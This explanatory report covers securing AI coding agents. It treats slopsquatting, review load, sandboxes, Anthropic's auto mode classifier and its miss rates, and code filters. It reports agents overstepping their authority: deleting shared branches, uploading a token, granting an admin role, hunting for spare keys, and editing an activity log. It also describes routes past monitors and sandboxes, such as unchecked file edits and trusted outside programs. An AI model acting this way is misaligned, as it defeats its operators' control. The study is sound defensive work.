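Secret scanners search code for passwords and access keys. They are good at finding keys in a known format, but can miss a password that looks like ordinary text. They take little computing power and should run before code leaves the programmer's machine. Once a key has reached a shared repository, the owner has to replace it, not just delete it, because someone may already have copied it.

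Packages need a different check because a model may name one that doesn't exist. It might combine familiar words into a plausible name, or use a module's name as if it were the name of the package that contains it. Most programs use packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and neither of these reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore ask popular models many programming questions, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. If a model later suggests one of those names to someone who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on that person's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

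In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected almost 200,000 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. 104 of the made-up names came from all five models, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with one package. The models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that can search the package registry may make fewer of these mistakes.

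Attackers do not seem to be exploiting this on a large scale. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared on a registry within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one of them. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Checking whether a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the suspicious names in their tests were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Scanning for known flaws also misses new malicious packages, because nobody has reported them yet.

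It is safer for the deployer to keep a list of vetted packages and block the installation of anything else. A package name invented by the model will then fail to install even if an attacker has registered it. Somebody has to maintain the list and respond quickly to requests, or programmers will look for ways around it.

A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, including packages that other packages bring in. Most also record a fingerprint of each package's contents. Every installation then uses the same code, and a reviewer can see any new package as a change to the file. But a lock file doesn't show whether a package is safe. If an agent adds a malicious package and updates the lock file, every later installation will include the malware.

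Some packages run code during installation, so a check before merging comes too late to protect a machine where the agent has already installed one. The approved list therefore has to apply wherever the agent works.

### Security tests

Scanners have little information about what a particular program is supposed to allow, so many overlook missing permission checks. If a shop lets customers see only their own orders, for example, a query that fetches anyone's order can still look normal. A security test can catch this flaw by logging in as one customer, requesting another's order and checking that the program denies access. Deployers can reuse these tests, so one written after an incident will catch the same flaw if an agent reintroduces it.

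Security tests miss any attack that nobody thought of, and good ones take time and skill to write. An agent can draft them quickly, but if it left a permission check out of the code, it may also leave out the test for it. A person should at least decide which attacks the tests have to cover.

Ordinary tests can miss security losses, so they can't replace security checks. When Chen and colleagues accepted any revision that passed the program's existing tests, the reviewing model detected hidden security losses in 22 of 96 runs.

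### Human review

A human reviewer can ask whether a change is a good idea at all, such as a shortcut for administrators. Reviewers also have knowledge of the business that scanners lack. But they get tired, they miss subtle flaws and their time is expensive.

People may also trust generated code too much. In an early experiment, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave participants several security-related programming tasks. Those who could use an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure programs, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Another experiment from that period, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), found only 10% more security bugs among people who wrote C with an assistant. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date. Perry and colleagues also studied people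 writing code, not reviewing someone else's, but their result is still a good reason not to treat the confidence of whoever requested the code as a security check.

The more pressing problem now is the volume of code to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the shared code, rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

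| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate is a very limited measure of security. Teams reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a search page that is open to SQL injection still returns the right results, so the flaw may go unnoticed for years. When someone does discover it, the team will probably fix the query in a new change rather than reverse the original one.

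The number of flaws can also grow while the share of changes with flaws stays the same. Suppose 2% of changes introduce a security flaw both before and after the company adopts AI. A developer who goes from 21 to 44 changes a month will then introduce about twice as many flaws. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold in the study. The study covered only one company and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, its measures miss defects and incidents.

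Automated review filled much of the gap at this company, but its value for security is uncertain. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities. It often missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mostly on minor issues such as style and typos. Current models are better at finding flaws, but a deployer should test an automated reviewer on past flaws from the deployer's own code before letting it replace people.

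He et al. recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. A sensible rule would require human review of any change that affects logins, permissions, payments or package lists, and accept low-risk changes if they pass automated checks. Keeping changes small also helps, because few people can read a thousand lines of generated code carefully.

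### Tracing flaws after release

Some flaws will get through, so a deployer needs to know where its code came from. For each change, it can record the model and agent version, the instructions and who approved it. Versions change quickly, and Claude Code went through ten releases while Andročec was generating the applications. With these records, a team that finds a flaw can look for others from the same source. Similarly, if a package turns out to be malicious, lock files show which products contain it.

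The company in He and colleagues' study labelled pull requests that it attributed to AI, and by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests had the label. When that many have it, an "AI" label doesn't narrow the search much, so labelling the model and version is more useful.

A team that finds one flaw should also search for similar code elsewhere. In the C and C++ tasks, agents explained about three quarters of their vulnerable choices by saying they had followed similar code in the project, so any flaw left in place can be copied into new code. Tracing takes little effort once the records exist, but it doesn't help with flaws that only attackers know about.

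### Official guidance

NIST's 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI (Special Publication 800-218A) is mainly for organisations that build AI models or put them into products. It doesn't distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because it assumes that an organisation will check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. The principle is sound, but it doesn't help a company decide what to do when it has more code than its reviewers can read.

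The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a practical guide for users of AI code assistants in 2025. It supplies wording for standing instructions to the assistant on topics such as checking inputs, protecting secrets and avoiding invented packages, and states that programmers remain responsible for the resulting code. It also recommends asking the assistant to criticise and improve its own code.

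The evidence supports the OpenSSF's advice on instructions better than its advice on repeated self-improvement. Kadam found that, for the same number of model calls, self-refinement generally did no better than generating several answers and choosing the best. Deployers should also adapt any standard wording to the program. Otherwise, the model may add unnecessary features, such as the login systems Andročec got in applications that have no users.

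## How deployers can limit what a coding agent does

Checking code before a merge cannot stop the commands a coding agent runs while it works, because those take effect immediately. An agent on a programmer's computer usually has the programmer's privileges, so it can read the same files, use the same passwords and reach the same servers. It also reads text that strangers wrote, such as package documentation, bug reports and web pages. Hiding instructions in such text, as CAISI's red team did in its hijacking tests, is usually called prompt injection.

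Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic says these agents were overeager, meaning they were trying to help but went further than the user wanted. Limits on actions work against both overeager and hijacked agents, because they don't depend on why the agent acted.

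### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Suppose the agent building the shop's search page is installing a package that recognises misspelt product names. It needs to write to the project folder and download from a package registry. It doesn't need the programmer's email, the customer database or the right to publish the website. If the deployer runs the agent under a separate account without any of these, there will be little for a malicious package to steal.

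Deployers are tempted to grant an agent too much access because they can't easily predict everything it will need. Agents can also grant too much access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents on programmers' own machines, argues that the surrounding software should be able to tighten an agent's limits while the agent works, for example by stopping it from starting new programs during a step that should only read files.

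### Asking a person first

Claude Code originally needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. If the command installed a package, the user could check the package's name and refuse if it looked wrong. But a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day and stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem to read plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

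Approval prompts are more useful if the deployer saves them for a few serious actions, such as publishing code. But rules that look for particular text can miss the same command written differently. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" has this weakness, and suggests a custom check of the whole command where the limit must be firmer.

### How auto mode decides

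Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans that August. It replaces most permission prompts with a monitor built around a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Not every action reaches the classifier:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, or anything the user's narrow rules already allow | Goes ahead |
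| Writing or editing files inside the project folder | Goes ahead, because the user can review the changes in version control |
| Other shell commands, web requests, outside tools, starting another agent, or file operations outside the project | The classifier decides |

Auto mode suspends broad rules that let the agent run any code, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, so an approved command can include a harmful option that the classifier never checks. Deployers can use a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay.

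The install command normally goes to the classifier. By default, the classifier allows packages already listed in the project's manifest, the file that lists its required packages. If the agent picks a new package, the classifier must determine whether the user's request covers it. A company with its own package registry can name it in the settings, and the classifier should then block installs from public registries. The agent can add a package to the manifest without a check, although the classifier may detect the edit in the record of the agent's actions, so a firm block on packages outside a vetted list is still worth having.

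#### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which keeps most injected instructions away from the classifier. If an injection causes the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block the transfer without seeing the injection.

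However, the classifier lacks some useful facts. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic tried including the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, but the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it was given the agent's actions alone, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added a few facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

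The agent itself still reads everything, so a second safeguard scans incoming text for injections. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the text and keep to the user's request.

#### Two stages, and a way back to the user

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage looks at the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs only occasionally.

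When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, the process ends.

Users can override many blocks by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a direct request to do so can. The classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code outside the company, whatever the user says. Companies can add their own bans, including rules that block a command before it reaches the classifier.

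### Auto mode's measured errors

At launch, Anthropic measured the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Per 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40, but the classifier then misses two to three times as many overeager actions. This tradeoff makes sense for a product meant to reduce interruptions, but a deployer who could suffer more harm from a missed action might prefer to use only the stricter first stage.

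The 17% is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval for the true rate. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074

The classifier may miss between 9.4% and 29.7% of such actions. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it may leave out subtler ones.

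In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic has not found a rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixes this without causing worse problems.

#### Compared with people clicking "approve"

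Whether these error rates are acceptable depends partly on how well people catch dangerous commands. For its August 2026 comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

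Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both missed the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of approval fatigue.

The testers worked in an artificial test environment, though, where a bad command could not hurt their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about dangerous commands. People may be more careful with their employer's live database, and they would know more about what a command could damage. The study shows that auto mode beats habitual clicking when a command is obviously dangerous, but not that it beats careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

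Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, a grading model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

#### Why another test found 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, reports the least favourable result for auto mode. It used 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the scope or the risk unclear. The prompts covered four routine jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

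Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that the agent took 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of the unauthorised actions and missed 115. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without checking. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits of this kind. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did check.

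The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had alarmed somebody in real work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the possible scope was narrowest, compared with 77.6% when it was widest, so it seems to detect large unauthorised operations more readily than small ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used different kinds of work.

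Neither figure measures how often an agent oversteps in ordinary use, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since the study in April 2026. Even so, a deployer shouldn't rely on auto mode to interpret vague instructions about shared systems. Naming the exact branch or job and requiring a person's approval for deletions there is safer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a larger benchmark that the same research group has since built, with 69 tasks, some of them based on real accidents such as GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017.

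#### Results under attack

Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests the classifier had not merely memorized the examples.

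Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the ten attempts at each scenario are too alike to count separately, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

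OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the same test, but its automatic reviewer made a clearer difference. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser tools for both products, so the results may not reflect how either product performs as sold.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Fifteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the zero success rate did not hold for every attack.

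### Judging a command by its effects

A classifier that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command will do. For example, a command to install a package includes the package's name but not the contents of its installation script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in each project defines what the command's "clean" step deletes, so the same command deletes only the build files in one project but also deletes the source code and the project's history in another.

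Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated container and records what it changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, the container keeps the changes. Otherwise the system restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Tests of Caper used 102 ordinary-looking tasks that told the agent to use tools with hidden harmful behaviour. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In Claude Code, with the same agent and judging model, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode's own procedure, compared with 6.9% under Caper. Caper blocked the necessary command in only 2% of the harmless twins. On 682 tasks from another research group's benchmark, where the harm was often visible in the command, the harm rate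 fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model. They also designed the 102 tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses, and did not test attackers who adapt, for example with a script that does nothing harmful until it is outside the test container. Still, the comparison is a strong reason to check a command's effects as well as its text. Doing so added only about half a second to each approved command.

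Running a command first is safe only if it can't affect anything outside the container. The container therefore has no open internet access, but a deployer could let it reach a package registry so the install command works.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox sets limits before the agent starts, so nobody has to judge each command. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder, and sends internet traffic through a proxy, a program that can refuse connections to unapproved addresses. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts, so they apply to a package's installation script even if the agent knows nothing about it. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

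A sandbox that stops an agent from changing files outside the project may still let the agent read them, so the deployer should separately block access to folders that contain passwords or keys.

Installing the package for the search page requires connecting to the registry and probably to nothing else, so an installation script that tries to contact an unknown server should fail. *Sandlock* recommends rules that specify the type of request and the exact address, because a list of approved websites is often too coarse. For example, a rule might allow downloads from a code-hosting site but forbid uploads.

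Network limits can't prevent every leak. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any approach that lets traffic out can leak data the agent can read. Filters can also miss a route out. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot this way.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised some of its designs after failures along permitted network routes. The company argues for fixed limits on files, networks and programs rather than relying only on prompts and the model's behaviour. This seems right for the most serious risks, because a fixed limit works the same way however persuasive a prompt injection is. Fixed limits need maintenance, though, since each new tool or website may require another exception.

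### Short-lived credentials

An agent can send any password or key it can read to anyone it can reach. The simplest protection is to keep credentials away from it. Installing a public package doesn't require credentials, so the shop's agent should have none during that step.

When the agent does need a credential, the deployer can issue one that works for a single repository and expires within an hour or so. A thief can still use it during that time, but a copy found later in a log won't work. More safely, the proxy can hold the key outside the sandbox and add it only to approved requests, so the agent never sees it.

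Leaving spare credentials on an agent's machine is risky even without an attacker. When one of Anthropic's agents failed to log in to a service, it searched settings files for other keys instead of asking the user. Auto mode tries to block such searches, but the search would have found nothing if the machine had held no other keys.

### Weaknesses in the isolation itself

Sandboxes and version checks have flaws of their own. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven weaknesses in four coding products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* explains that the agent could often stay within its limits while a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on files the agent had written. OpenAI and Cursor's maker fixed the problems in their products, and OpenAI paid the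 researchers a reward. Google accepted two findings about Antigravity as valid but rated them less severe because they were hard to exploit, and did not fix them.

Pillar objected that an attack needs only a programmer who trusts a malicious repository, which is an everyday risk. Whoever is right, deployers can keep the agent's folder away from programs that run its contents automatically. A separate virtual machine, which has its own operating system, makes this easier. The risk returns when someone copies the agent's work out of the virtual machine, so a person should check changes to settings and build files especially carefully.

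Plug-ins add features to a coding agent. Plug-in marketplaces approve one exact version of each plug-in, and agents are supposed to install only that version. In September, researchers at Air Security found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not properly check that they had received the approved version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot by 21 September, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Deployers should therefore keep agents up to date, allow few plug-ins, and stop using products their makers no longer fix.

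Capable agents can also find weaknesses themselves. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that sets up containers with known kinds of flaws, and reports that leading models can find and exploit them. This is a good reason to fix known flaws quickly and to limit network access from outside the sandbox as well, though it doesn't mean that the models can escape from a well-maintained container.

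### Logs and recovery

Logs help a deployer work out what happened when a limit fails. For the install command, a useful log records the package and its version, who or what approved the installation, which files changed and which addresses the install script contacted. Unlike a lock file, it also shows which machines installed the package.

*Tracekit Box* points out that many sandboxes keep their log on the same machine as the agent, which makes the log weak evidence. An agent or attacker who gains control of the machine might alter the log, much as Mythos 5 edited its public activity during the AISI incident. The deployer should send records to a separate system that the agent can't change. The log should also include blocked actions, since a series of them may indicate an attack or just a missing entry in the settings.

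Recovery depends on a copy that the agent can't reach. Version control can restore committed code, but not uncommitted work or files outside the project. A snapshot of the whole sandbox, taken before the install command, lets the deployer remove the package and everything its script left behind. Databases need backups under a different account, because an agent that can delete a database may also be able to delete backups stored beside it.

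Leaving recovery to the agent is risky. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent what each command has changed and lets it undo the changes. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. On the larger benchmark, the harm rate was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% for an agent without any approval system, a difference that could be due to chance.

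Restoring a snapshot doesn't make a leaked password secret again, so the deployer has to cancel the password and look for signs that someone used it. Similarly, a monitor can stop an action before it happens but can't reverse one it has allowed, which also limits what any monitor can enforce in theory. Before an agent starts work, the deployer should identify the actions that nobody could undo, such as publishing code or emailing customers, and either block them or require a person's approval.

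## How safety filters work and how often they err

A filter has to judge whether a command is harmful, usually from text alone, whereas a sandbox limits damage without that judgement. Deployers can write their own filters, buy them or download them, and developers run filters on the models they host. In a coding product, a missed flaw can end up in a live program, and a wrongful block interrupts a programmer's work.

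### What filters read and what they do

| Filter | What it reads | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The user's request, sometimes with earlier messages | Whether the model will answer an innocent request with insecure code |
| Output filter | The model's answer, sometimes with the request | What the user will do with the answer |
| Code scanner used as a filter | The generated code | Who asked for the code, and what the program is supposed to forbid |

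Many filters give each text a score for how harmful it seems and compare the score with a threshold. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule as follows, where S(y) is the score of text y and τ is the threshold:

allow y if S(y) ≤ τ, otherwise block it

The score often comes from a small language model trained on labelled examples, which can run in less than a tenth of a second. Other filters use a large model to accept or reject the text according to a written policy. This is slower but handles unusual cases better. A code scanner has fixed rules instead of a sliding score, so the deployer adjusts it by choosing which rules to switch on and how severe a finding must be to count.

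To set a threshold, the deployer runs the filter on texts already labelled harmful or harmless and counts the errors at each setting. A lower threshold misses less and blocks more harmless text. If the score is a true probability of harm, p, then blocking is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful block

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the deployer should block anything more than 1% likely to be harmful. A filter's scores are rarely true probabilities, though, so the deployer still needs labelled samples from its own users' work.

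The right threshold also depends on what happens to flagged text. A filter can block it, attach a warning, rewrite it, or send the request to a less capable model. A needless warning does much less harm than a needless block, so a filter that only warns can have a lower threshold. Rewriting suits vulnerable code, because the user still needs the feature it provides, such as a shop's search page.

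### CodeShield's two stages

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source package of filters for AI agents that Meta uses in its own products. Its three main parts are PromptGuard 2, which looks for attempts to override a model's instructions; AlignmentCheck, which reads an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal; and CodeShield, which scans generated code.

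According to Meta's *CodeShield*, the scanner covers more than 50 types of weakness in the CWE catalogue and works in eight programming languages. Some of its rules match plain text patterns, and others take the structure of the code into account. The scan has two stages:

1. A quick scan takes under 100 milliseconds. If it finds nothing suspicious, the code passes.
2. If it finds a possible flaw, a more thorough scan follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average.

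In Meta's use, the first stage handles about 90% of inputs by itself, typically in under 70 milliseconds, so programmers will hardly notice the delay. The drawback is that the second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't find flaws that the first stage missed.

*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) gives CodeShield's reported accuracy as 96% precision and 79% recall on a labelled set of code completions. Precision is the share of flagged snippets that really are insecure, and recall is the share of insecure snippets that the scanner flags. Suppose a model writes 1,000 snippets, of which 300 are insecure:

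caught: 0.79 × 300 = 237

missed: 300 − 237 = 63

flagged in total: 237 / 0.96 ≈ 247

false alarms: 247 − 237 ≈ 10

Of the 753 snippets that pass, 63 are insecure. A clean scan therefore lowers the chance that a snippet is insecure from 30% to about 8%.

The scanner's 96% precision depends on how common insecure code is. Ten false alarms among 700 secure snippets is a false positive rate of about 1.4%. If a better model wrote only 30 insecure snippets in 1,000, the same scanner would catch about 24 of them and raise about 14 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 63%.

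Accuracy also depends on the type of flaw. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *BlueCodeAgent*, tested several filters on 140 insecure snippets and 140 repaired ones. They used the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

CodeShield's reported precision and recall correspond to an F1 of 0.87, but LlamaFirewall scored 0.06 in this test, so it caught fewer than ten of the 140 insecure snippets. Three ordinary code scanners also scored low, with CodeQL at 0.01, Semgrep at 0.13 and Bandit at 0.22. Most of the flaws probably matched no pattern in the scanners' rules.

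### Turning red-team findings into rules

Guo and colleagues' BlueCodeAgent uses the results of automated red-teaming to improve a judging model. The red-teaming part collects examples of biased requests, malicious requests, prompt injections and insecure code. For insecure code, GPT-4o writes pairs of snippets, one with a given weakness and one without.

When new code arrives, the system works as follows:

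1. It finds the three most similar examples in its collection.
2. A language model summarises them as a short list of rules.
3. The judging model checks the code against these rules. If it finds no flaw, the code passes.
4. If it reports a flaw, another model writes a test program that tries to trigger the flaw, and the system runs it in an isolated container.
5. The judging model makes a final decision based on the code, the rules and the test results.

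The rules are meant to reduce misses, and running the code is meant to reduce false alarms. The results on the 280 snippets were:

| Method | Insecure snippets missed | Repaired snippets flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 19 | 116 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o with rules | 11 | 120 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o with rules and test runs | 12 | 109 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 24 | 54 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rules | 17 | 62 | 0.76 |
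| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rules and test runs | 21 | 50 | 0.77 |

Both parts worked as intended, but the gains were small. GPT-4o still flagged 109 of the 140 repaired snippets, or 78%. A filter that flagged every snippet would get an F1 of 0.67 on this set, and GPT-4o with the whole system did barely better. Choosing Claude over GPT-4o made much more difference than adding the system to either model.

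Guo and colleagues also report that running the code reduced false positives by 19.3% on average. That figure matches the result for the version without rules, which missed more insecure code than the models did alone. With the rules, the average reduction was about 7%.

The system did far better on requests than on code. Its F1 for detecting malicious requests was 0.99 or 1.00, and nearly as high for biased requests and prompt injections. However, the harmless requests in these tests were ordinary programming tasks, which are easy to tell apart from a request for ransomware. The tests don't show how the system would treat a security engineer's request that sounds like an attack.

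Red-team findings helped most against similar problems. In the main tests, the stored examples and the test cases came from different risk categories. When Guo and colleagues used the same categories for both, the average improvement in F1 for insecure code rose from 0.04 to 0.09. A deployer that builds a filter this way will need to keep adding new findings.

### Code that serves both defence and attack

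Suppose the shop's owner asks for a program that sends injection attempts to the search page and reports which ones return records they shouldn't. A thief who wants the shop's data could ask for the same program in the same words. Only the owner has permission to test the site, but neither the request nor the code contains that fact.

The problem of dual-use code extends to ordinary programs. In one test of attacks on its own filters, Anthropic counted encrypting files on a remote server as a simple offensive task, although both ransomware and backup software do this.

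A filter can look for signs of malicious intent, such as a named target or an instruction to avoid detection. It can't rely on the user's explanation, because an attacker can lie. Some theoretical results suggest that no filter could always distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones.

Developers can instead check who is asking. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters against cyber misuse, and released Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, only to vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, 2026). Organisations can now apply for access through a verification programme. Checking identity handles legitimate security work much better than guessing intent from text, but it excludes people who haven't applied, and a criminal might still steal a verified user's account.

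In a policy paper on AI and security, Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical. A filter can still be worth having if it slows misuse or stops less skilled attackers.

### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

Filters for malicious requests have another problem, which is that malicious requests are probably rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests:

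malicious requests flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

malicious share of flagged requests: 95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

More than nine in ten flagged requests are harmless, even though the filter classifies about 99% of requests correctly. If the filter caught every malicious request, the malicious share of flagged requests would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%.

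A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would therefore mostly punish honest users. A flag works better as a reason to look more closely, for example with a slower, more accurate second filter.

If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 50 of them a day has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% chance of at least one wrongful block that day, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the errors tend to fall on the same people, so a security engineer whose requests all mention attacks may be wrongly blocked far more often than a web designer.

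Code scanners suffer less from this effect, because insecure code is much more common than malicious requests.

### What a stricter filter costs

Kumar and colleagues tested commercial filters, open-source filters and general-purpose models on attacks and on harmless prompts, including some that merely sound dangerous, such as medical or legal questions. Their "no free lunch" hypothesis is that any attempt to block more harm must make a system less useful or harder to use, by blocking more harmless text or causing longer delays.

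This table shows some of their F1 scores. SAGE is a set of harmful prompts, and PHTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Filter | SAGE | PHTest | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.07 |
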